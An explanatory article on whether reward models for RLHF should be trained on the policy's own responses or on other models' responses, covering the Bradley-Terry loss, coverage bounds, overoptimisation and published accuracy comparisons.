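# Policy-matched versus foreign-model responses in reward model training data

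## What are policy-matched and foreign responses, and how does a reward model learn from them?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Training a language model to score well with a reward model built from those preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are responses.

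Each comparison in a reward model's training data contains two model-written responses. The policy itself often writes them, but many comparisons instead use another model's answers, taken from an existing public dataset.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and answers. They sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask an annotator which is better, and train a reward model on the annotator's choices. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

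Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" Response A is "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps." Response B is "The heat of the oven makes the flour expand." The annotator picks A, and that choice is the label. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single score. To learn from the pair it needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

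$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response (A), $y_l$ is the losing one (B), and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model's score is $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert derives the formula by giving each item a positive strength $p$ and letting item $i$ beat item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$ gives the expression above. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation.

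Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset $D$. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3, it predicts the annotator's choice with probability 0.77, and the pair adds 0.26 to the total that training averages. With the scores swapped the probability drops to 0.23 and the contribution rises to 1.46. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the average down. The loss contains only responses that are in $D$. It puts no direct constraint on the score of any other response, and the reward model has to generalise to those.

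Reinforcement learning uses the finished reward model in a second objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the policy generates the response that the reward model scores. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, so it grows as the policy produces more responses that the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would rarely produce. The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

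Ackermann and colleagues explain the penalty as keeping the policy close to the reward model's training distribution. That explanation assumes the reference model wrote the training responses. If a different model wrote them, staying close to the reference model may not keep the policy close to the reward model's training data.

Best-of-N is a simpler use of the same scores. The policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence of best-of-N from the original policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 16 and about 6 for N = 1,000.

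Whichever method the developer uses, the distribution of responses in the comparisons can differ from the distribution the policy produces when the reward model scores it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences under the two distributions. The gap can open during training as the policy changes, which is called drift, or it can exist from the first step because another model wrote the responses being compared.

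### What counts as foreign

Policy-matched responses are training responses sampled from the policy that the reward model will supervise. Foreign responses come from another model. Both bread answers above are policy-matched. If the developer had taken them from another company's chatbot, they would be foreign, even with the same prompt and annotator. They might also have looked different, with a bold heading and a bulleted list of leavening agents. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change like this a response shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a response shift, the distribution of responses changes while the distribution of prompts stays the same. They distinguish it from a prompt shift, in which the prompts change.

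Most papers use the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" instead, with different meanings. In strict reinforcement learning usage, data is on-policy only if the newest version of the policy produced it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that work on preference data uses the word more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) count a response as on-policy if it came from either the fine-tuned starting model or the policy in training. So "off-policy" in the title of Ackermann and colleagues' paper refers to responses from an earlier version of the policy, while in other papers it refers to responses from a different company's model.

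"Online" and "offline" usually describe whether new data keeps arriving during training, not whose outputs the data contains, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. For example, a developer who samples from the policy once, collects labels and freezes the dataset has policy-matched data in an offline procedure.

Between the policy's own current output and a stranger's there are intermediate cases, which lineage puts in a rough order:

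- **An earlier checkpoint of the policy.** This is the ordinary situation in RLHF, since the comparisons come from the fine-tuned model and the policy then moves on.
- **Another size in the same family.** A developer might sample from a 70-billion-parameter model to train a reward model for its 8-billion-parameter sibling. The two probably share much of their training data and style, though not their ability.
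- **Another family.** The model has different training data, a different developer and often different habits of length and formatting.

Public datasets commonly pool responses from several model families. UltraFeedback, which appears often in this literature, has about 60,000 prompts with responses from a collection of models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that the responses in open datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models.

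The order is based on descent, so it may not match the measured distance between responses. A raw pretrained model and its chat-tuned descendant share all of their pretraining but may answer the bread question very differently. Lambert advises collecting comparisons from a closely related model because models have different patterns in their generations, but adds that the need for such data "is not well documented".

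### Who wrote, who labelled, and what the reward model was built from

Anyone building a reward model has to choose which model writes the responses, who or what labels them, and which base model to train as the reward model. These choices are easy to confuse, but *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates them unusually clearly, because it uses a different company's model for each role.

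| Role | Model | Varied between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the responses | Qwen3-8B-Base or Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| Labels the better response | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Base of the reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No |
| Policy in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | No |

The responses from Qwen3-8B-Base are policy-matched and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro are foreign. GPT-4.1's labels and the reward model's Llama base don't affect this classification. A dataset described as "AI feedback" or "synthetic preferences" may contain either kind of response. Whether a reward model benefits from sharing a lineage with its policy is a separate question, though a developer who builds everything from one model family will change both the source of the responses and the reward model's lineage at once.

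Even this design doesn't separate the effect of the responses' origin from the effect of their quality, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B-Base. Most comparisons of policy-matched and foreign data have some version of this problem, since the usual reason for using another model's responses is that they are better.

### Why direct preference optimisation does not settle the matter

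Many of the experiments on who should write preference data involve no separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the KL-penalised objective above and derives its exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own probability ratios serving as scores, an "implicit" reward model.

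In DPO studies, training on the policy's own responses often works better than training on another model's. In *CroCo* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter policy EuroLLM improved on its baseline in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. Training it on responses from the smaller aya-3B brought gains of at most 1.7 points and often none. Li and Khashabi found that the better source depended on the task for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with training on responses from a pool of models, training on its own responses raised its win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by about 3 points on creative writing and on personal recommendations.

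Such results may not carry over to reward models, because DPO uses the training responses differently. In DPO, the policy learns to make those responses more or less likely. A separate reward model only learns to score them, and the policy never trains on them. *3D-Properties* (2024) also reports that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both tend to fall during DPO training, while tokens absent from the pairs become more likely. This cannot happen in a scalar reward model, because it does not generate text.

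DPO also trains only on the preference pairs, whereas RLHF goes on to sample responses from the policy and score them. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Under DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving while the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. Under RLHF, the reward score and the win rate both rose over the range they tested.

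Lin and colleagues also trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on UltraFeedback, then tested both on UltraFeedback prompts with new responses from Llama-3-8B models. The implicit model did worse, as it did in their other tests under distribution shift, where it trailed by 3% on average and 7% at most. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to a heavier reliance on particular tokens. Implicit models lost ground when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but matched or beat explicit ones when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Responses from a different model differ largely in wording, so results from DPO may well overstate the harm that foreign responses do to an ordinary reward model.

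A direct comparison partly supports this. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, and varies how close the starting model is to a fixed set of preference data. On a safety dataset, using the closer starting model raised DPO's rate of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%. PPO's rate was already 99.5% and could barely improve, rising to 99.6%. On helpfulness, where both methods could improve, they gained about equally, with DPO up 2.6 points and PPO up 2.8. DPO results are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about reward models, but are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

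### Measuring the difference

The test of a reward model that takes the least compute is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, which puts random guessing at 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a reward model that gives the yeast answer 0.31 and the oven answer 0.30 gets full credit for the pair. Accuracy also depends on the test set, and a reward model can score differently on foreign pairs than on the policy's own pairs, but papers often report only one of the two figures.

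A downstream result measures the quality of the policy after training or best-of-N selection with the reward model, which is what developers ultimately want to improve. Zhang and colleagues measure their medical policies by win rate against a stronger Qwen model, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and by score on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against expert-written criteria. Downstream tests require a full training run for each reward model, and a more accurate reward model does not always do better on them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained to reason before judging with others trained to answer immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate on static tests but generally no better at training a policy.

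Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step of such experiments, so many use a gold reward model in its place. Gao and colleagues, who introduced this set-up, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses sampled from the policy. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. When they then optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The comparisons were policy-matched at the outset, so matching alone does not prevent that decline.

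The gold model can score every response at every stage of training, but it replaces human preferences with those of another network. Some of the responses it scores may also be unlike its own training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that its gold model's preferences may change with its inputs, so a widening gap between proxy and gold may not be due only to the proxy's error.

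## Why would it matter which model wrote the training responses?

Training a reward model minimises its average error over the pairs in its dataset. If the reward model can't get every pair right, it ends up most accurate on the kinds of response that appear most often. Those kinds depend on which model wrote the responses, so a reward model trained on one model's responses may judge another's poorly.

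Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a short argument. Their subject is drift, but no step requires the writer and the policy to be related, so the argument applies equally to foreign responses. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the training responses and $\pi$ the policy whose responses the reward model must score. Let $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\theta)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over pairs from $\mu$, and $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ the same loss averaged over pairs from $\pi$, with the same annotators labelling both. Given unlimited data, training on each kind of pair finds

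$$\theta_\mu = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\mu(\theta), \qquad \theta_\pi = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta),$$

and therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\mu) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

The inequality holds because $\theta_\pi$ is, by definition, the setting with the lowest loss on the policy's pairs. The two sides can differ only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of $\theta$ reproduces the annotators' true preference probabilities, and the distribution of responses has changed, so that $\pi$ differs from $\mu$. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same, so are the two losses. If some setting of $\theta$ does reproduce the true probabilities, it minimises both losses, since true probabilities give the lowest expected loss on any set of pairs. Even when both conditions hold, the two sides can be equal, because the same imperfect setting may minimise both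 losses.

Ackermann and colleagues treat misspecification as the normal case, because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Collecting more pairs from $\mu$ doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to $\theta_\mu$, which is the wrong target even though it is the result of training on infinitely many comparisons. A policy that maximises the resulting scores will generally not be the best policy, however long it trains.

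A toy problem illustrates why it matters which model wrote the training responses. The policy picks points on a plane instead of writing text. The true reward has many peaks and dips, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units. After training on samples from the initial policy, the reward model ranked that policy's samples accurately. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

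### A reward model that uses only length

A simpler constructed case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reward model's only input is which response in a pair is longer. It then has one adjustable number, $d$, the longer response's score minus the shorter one's, and it predicts that annotators prefer the longer response with probability $\sigma(d)$. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 65% of the foreign model's pairs, perhaps because its long answers are thorough, but in only 40% of the policy's pairs, perhaps because the policy's long answers ramble.

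If annotators prefer the longer response in a share $p$ of the pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$. Training on foreign pairs therefore gives $d = \log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$, and training on the policy's pairs gives $d = \log(0.40/0.60) = -0.41$. The foreign-trained model always favours the longer response, so it is right on 40% of the policy's pairs. The matched model always favours the shorter one and is right on 60%. Their losses on the policy's pairs are

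$$\text{foreign-trained:}\quad -0.4\log 0.65 - 0.6 \log 0.35 = 0.172 + 0.630 \approx 0.80$$

$$\text{matched:}\quad -0.4\log 0.40 - 0.6 \log 0.60 = 0.367 + 0.306 \approx 0.67$$

The foreign-trained model has a loss of 0.80 on the policy's pairs. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so on this policy the foreign-trained model is worse than no reward model. It would be 65% accurate on held-out foreign pairs, and a developer who tested it only on those would see nothing wrong. With 10,000 of these pairs, the accuracy estimate is typically within half a percentage point of the true value. Ten million pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not change the loss on the policy's pairs.

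Now suppose that what decides preference is correctness. Exactly one response in each pair is correct, and annotators choose it 90% of the time whatever its length. The longer response is the correct one in 68.75% of foreign pairs and 37.5% of the policy's pairs, which reproduces the original figures:

$$0.6875 \times 0.9 + 0.3125 \times 0.1 = 0.65, \qquad 0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0.40.$$

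If the reward model also receives correctness as an input, with an adjustable bonus $b$ for the correct response, then enough data from either set of pairs leads to $b = \log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $d = 0$. Both reward models are 90% accurate on the policy's pairs, with a loss of 0.33. The gap disappears because neither model uses length any more, even though length is still related to preference differently in the two datasets.

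### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

Making a reward model larger doesn't remove one source of misspecification, the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Because real reward models are large networks, they may still seem closer to the second version of the example than to the first. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues that modern machine learning models with enormous numbers of parameters are expressive enough to be approximately well specified.

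Suppose annotators prefer response A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Scores that fit the A–B and B–C comparisons exactly would imply that A beats C 94% of the time. No set of scores can match all three preference rates, so training reaches a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. If the model writing the responses produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the best-fitting scores imply that A beats C 90% of the time. If a different model produces B only 10% of the time and A and C 45% each, they imply 56%. The second estimate is closer to the true 50% because that model's data contains many direct comparisons of A and C. Training on the first model's data would therefore produce a poor reward model for a policy that mostly writes A and C, even though the reward model was free to give each response any score.

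*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal reward model depends on the policy that generated its data. The paper compares the model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, which depend on the opponents a player has faced. It proposes using a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. Because a preference model doesn't have to reconcile one pair with another, Munos and colleagues consider it essentially independent of which policy generated the data, though finite data and distribution shift can still affect its accuracy.

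Annotators who each follow the Bradley-Terry model but have different tastes will generally not follow it as a group. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study what happens in such groups when near-copies of an existing response are added to a dataset. The standard fitting method ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the dataset, so extra copies of one response shift the averages and change the learned scores. In a case study with language models as annotators, they added near-copies to a set of answers to one prompt. The standard reward model changed much more than a version that gives less weight to similar responses. If a model family has habitual phrasings, its responses could add such near-copies to a dataset without anyone intending it.

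### When the writer stops mattering

The argument for policy-matched responses fails when the reward model can represent the true preferences and the foreign responses cover what the policy writes. Ge and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood, the method behind the Bradley-Terry loss, in settings where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. For well-specified models, which can represent that relation, they prove that no method using the same training data can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. For misspecified models, they show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, in cases where importance weighting finds the right one. Importance weighting counts each example according to how likely it is under the new distribution.

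Even in the well-specified case, a shift increases the amount of data needed. Ge and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss when scores are a weighted sum of features. With $k$ features, $n$ training examples and a shift of size $r$ in the inputs, their bound on the excess loss is proportional to $(k + r^2)/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 features, a shift of size 10 doubles the bound, so a developer would need about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound applies only above a sample size of order $k^4(1 + r^6)$, which is around $10^{14}$ here. Real preference datasets are many orders of magnitude smaller, so the result has little bearing on them unless this threshold is loose, which Ge and colleagues concede it may be.

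Coverage matters because the training pairs may not determine the true reward, even when the reward model can represent it. If the correct response is always the longer one in the foreign pairs, the earlier reward model with both length and correctness as inputs always gives both bonuses to the same response, so training can determine only their sum, 2.20. A model that puts all of it on length fits the foreign pairs exactly as well as one that puts all of it on correctness. On the policy's pairs, the length-based model is again only 40% accurate. Its loss is 1.42, higher than before because its predictions are more confident.

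### Measuring coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage with a ratio of probabilities. A training distribution $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C.$$

If the policy gives a response a probability of 20% and the foreign model gives it 2%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 10. If the foreign model never writes that response, the ratio is infinite and coverage fails.

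The ratio limits how much an error can grow when the reward model moves from one distribution to the other. If $e(x, y)$ is the reward model's error on a response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, e^2\right] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^2\big].$$

With $C = 10$, a mean squared error of 0.01 on the foreign model's responses could become 0.1 on the policy's. This worst case occurs only if all the error falls on responses that the policy writes ten times as often as the foreign model does. A large $C$ therefore means a weak guarantee, but the actual error may still be small.

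For RLHF, Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le O\big(C \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $J$ is the KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it, $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. Here $C$ has to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps the trained policy within $2R/\beta$ of it when the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. DPO has no such protection and needs coverage of every possible policy, which is another reason not to read its results across to reward models.

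The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote the training responses. With a foreign writer, the ratio splits in two:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL penalty limits $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ only on average, and Song and colleagues note that a rare response can still have an exponentially large ratio. The penalty does not affect $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\mu$, which is fixed before reinforcement learning begins.

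For long responses the maximum ratio is almost useless as a number. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability only 10% higher than the foreign model does, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average in place of the maximum:

$$C_{\mathrm{avg}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\pi/\mu)^2\big]}.$$

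Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error in training. If the foreign model and the policy differ only in how often they write one particular response, 2% of the time for the foreign model and 20% for the policy, $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is about 1.6. They also show how to separate the effect of changed prompts from that of changed responses. More comparisons can lower the training error, and comparisons closer to the policy can lower $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$, but they give no rule for dividing a budget between the two.

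Their framework allows several models to write the data. If a share $s$ of the training responses to each prompt comes from the policy itself, the definition of coverage implies that $\pi/\mu$ can't exceed $1/s$. For example, if 20% of the responses to each prompt are policy-matched, the ratio is at most 5, whichever models wrote the other 80%. The cap applies to the policy as it was when the developer sampled from it, and it loosens as the policy changes. Foreign responses can also improve coverage by supplying good answers that the policy rarely writes now but may learn to write.

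Coverage can also be defined by features instead of exact wording. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The data then covers a feature to the extent that the two responses in a pair differ in it independently of the other features. A foreign model can therefore cover a policy without ever writing the same sentence. For example, foreign pairs can separate correctness from length if the correct response is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, but not if it is always longer. This standard seems more realistic for two model families, since their exact responses will almost never match, but it relies on the reward model having the right features.

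### Low training error does not guarantee a good policy

According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. The result describes how bad the policy could be given a known bound on the reward model's error, but does not estimate how often such policies occur.

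A reward model can have a low average error on a foreign model's responses and still lead a policy to write bad ones. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, the best response has a true reward of 0.9, and the foreign model writes a certain worthless response, with a true reward of 0, once in 1,000 samples. If the reward model gives that response a score of 1 and scores everything else perfectly, its mean squared error on the foreign model's samples is 0.001. A policy that maximises the score with no KL penalty will write the worthless response every time, with a regret of 0.9. If the foreign model had written it once in a million samples, the training error would be a thousand times smaller and the regret would be the same.

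A low enough error guarantees a good policy if the training distribution is fixed and covers every possible response. If the foreign model writes each response with probability at least $p$, a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ limits the error on any single response to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. With $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, no score is off by more than 0.1, and the regret is at most 0.2. But for any error above zero, some other training distribution allows the policy to fail.

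Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for a reward model of exactly the right form, so misspecification plays no part. They construct a problem with four possible responses where the policy that picks the highest-scoring response has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons the reward model trains on. A "pessimistic" method, which lowers the scores of responses that the data covers poorly, has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. They see the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism.

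These failures are worse than a random sample of the policy's responses would suggest, because reinforcement learning makes overrated responses more common. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" for this reason.

The spread of a reward model's scores, like its accuracy, depends on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the initial policy writes, both the learned and the true reward rise slowly in training. The same reward model can spread out one policy's scores and bunch another's together, so different policies can need different reward models. Foreign pairs might cause this problem if, for example, they differed mainly in fluency. A reward model trained on them could give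 almost the same score to every response from an already fluent policy. It might rank those responses correctly, but the policy would improve very slowly.

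## How accurate is a reward model on responses from a model it was not trained on?

Theory gives reasons to expect a reward model to be less accurate on responses from a model it was not trained on, but it doesn't predict how much less. The simplest way to measure the drop is to compare the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs like those in its training data with its accuracy on pairs written by the policy. Most published figures are drops of this kind, but they are hard to interpret because the policy's pairs may be harder for any reward model to judge.

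Let $A_{\mu \to \pi}$ be the pairwise accuracy, on pairs written by $\pi$, of a reward model trained on pairs written by $\mu$. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\mu \to \mu} - A_{\mu \to \pi} = \underbrace{\big(A_{\mu \to \mu} - A_{\pi \to \pi}\big)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\big(A_{\pi \to \pi} - A_{\mu \to \pi}\big)}_{\text{cost of foreign training data}}$$

A developer deciding whether to collect policy-matched comparisons needs to know how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on another model's responses. Measuring this loss requires a second reward model trained on the policy's own pairs, and few studies include one.

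Pairs of responses from the same policy can be much harder to judge than pairs from a dataset that pools strong and weak models, because their rewards tend to be closer. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and one response's true reward is 2 higher than the other's, they choose it 88% of the time, so a reward model's expected accuracy on such pairs is at most 88%. When the rewards differ by 0.5, the maximum is 62%. A reward model trained on pooled data would therefore be less accurate on a single policy's pairs than on pooled pairs, even if the source of its training responses made no difference.

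### Two figures that measure something else

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey the evidence on response shift, which they call response OOD (out-of-distribution). Their example is that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. They cite one study in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% and another in which it dropped by up to 7%. Neither figure measures the effect of having a different model write the responses.

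The 72.3% comes from an experiment on translation. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model by today's standards. It was 72.3% accurate on English summaries from Summarize From Feedback, a dataset of human comparisons. When they machine-translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German, average accuracy fell to 65.7%. When they translated only the prompts (the texts to be summarised), it was 70.3%.

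This design uses the same pairs in both languages, so any difference in quality between the originals and the translations comes from the translation. But a reward model trained on English summaries may be bad at judging French ones. Responses from two model families that both write in English probably differ much less than an English summary and its French translation, so the 6.6-point loss is a poor estimate of the loss from switching between such families.

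LeVine and colleagues' results on confidence may be more useful. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Their reward model's average miscalibration rose from 14.5% to 20.0% when they translated the responses, and fell to 10.8% when they translated only the prompts. In a separate experiment, they randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words. When they changed only a few, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original text. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real shift, though the reward model behaved much the same on translated responses as on text with about 15% of its words changed. If another family's responses also count as a mild change, a reward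 model could make more mistakes on them without a matching drop in confidence.

They also tried to detect the shift from the two scores in a pair, using $-\log(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1})$, which is high when both scores are low. Given one translated pair and one original, this measure correctly identified the translated pair about 73% of the time. That could be enough to detect a shift across a large batch, but it is too unreliable to flag individual pairs.

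The 7% drop is the largest gap Lin and colleagues found between implicit and explicit reward models. In most of their tests, the prompts and annotators changed along with the responses.

Their test on new Llama-3-8B answers to UltraFeedback prompts addresses the question more directly, since GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the same procedure as the originals. But they report the accuracies only in a chart. They didn't train a reward model on Llama's responses, and they don't mention controlling for length or for the quality gap within each pair. UltraFeedback's pairs come from several models and the new pairs from one model at a time, so one set could be substantially harder to judge than the other.

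### What cross-training reveals

Lin and colleagues included the second reward model in other experiments, where they trained on each of three datasets and tested on all of them. The drop can therefore be split, although the prompts and annotators changed too. Their explicit Gemma-2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback was 77.7% accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares that with its accuracy on HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models.

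| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on the test dataset | Total drop from 77.7% | Difference in difficulty | Cost of foreign training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.0% | 70.4% | 19.7 | 7.3 | 12.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 74.4% | 74.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

More than a third of the drop on HH-RLHF appears even for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so that part reflects harder pairs or noisier labels. The remaining 12.4 points come from training on a different dataset, but who wrote the responses can explain only some of them. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled HH-RLHF, and their standards for a good answer may differ.

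On Chatbot Arena, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena's own pairs. UltraFeedback is much larger, which may have made up for the poorer match. Both datasets also contain responses from many models, so both reward models were trained on a variety of styles. We can't infer from this result how well a reward model trained on responses from a single foreign model family would do.

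These are small reward models from 2024, and LeVine and colleagues' model is even older. Current reward models start from language models trained on far more varied text, so there is little reason to expect accuracy drops of the same size.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) reports a result more favourable to foreign data. Its reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated this reward on answers from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze it and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. They checked all 25,600 responses from each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy didn't learn to inflate its scores.

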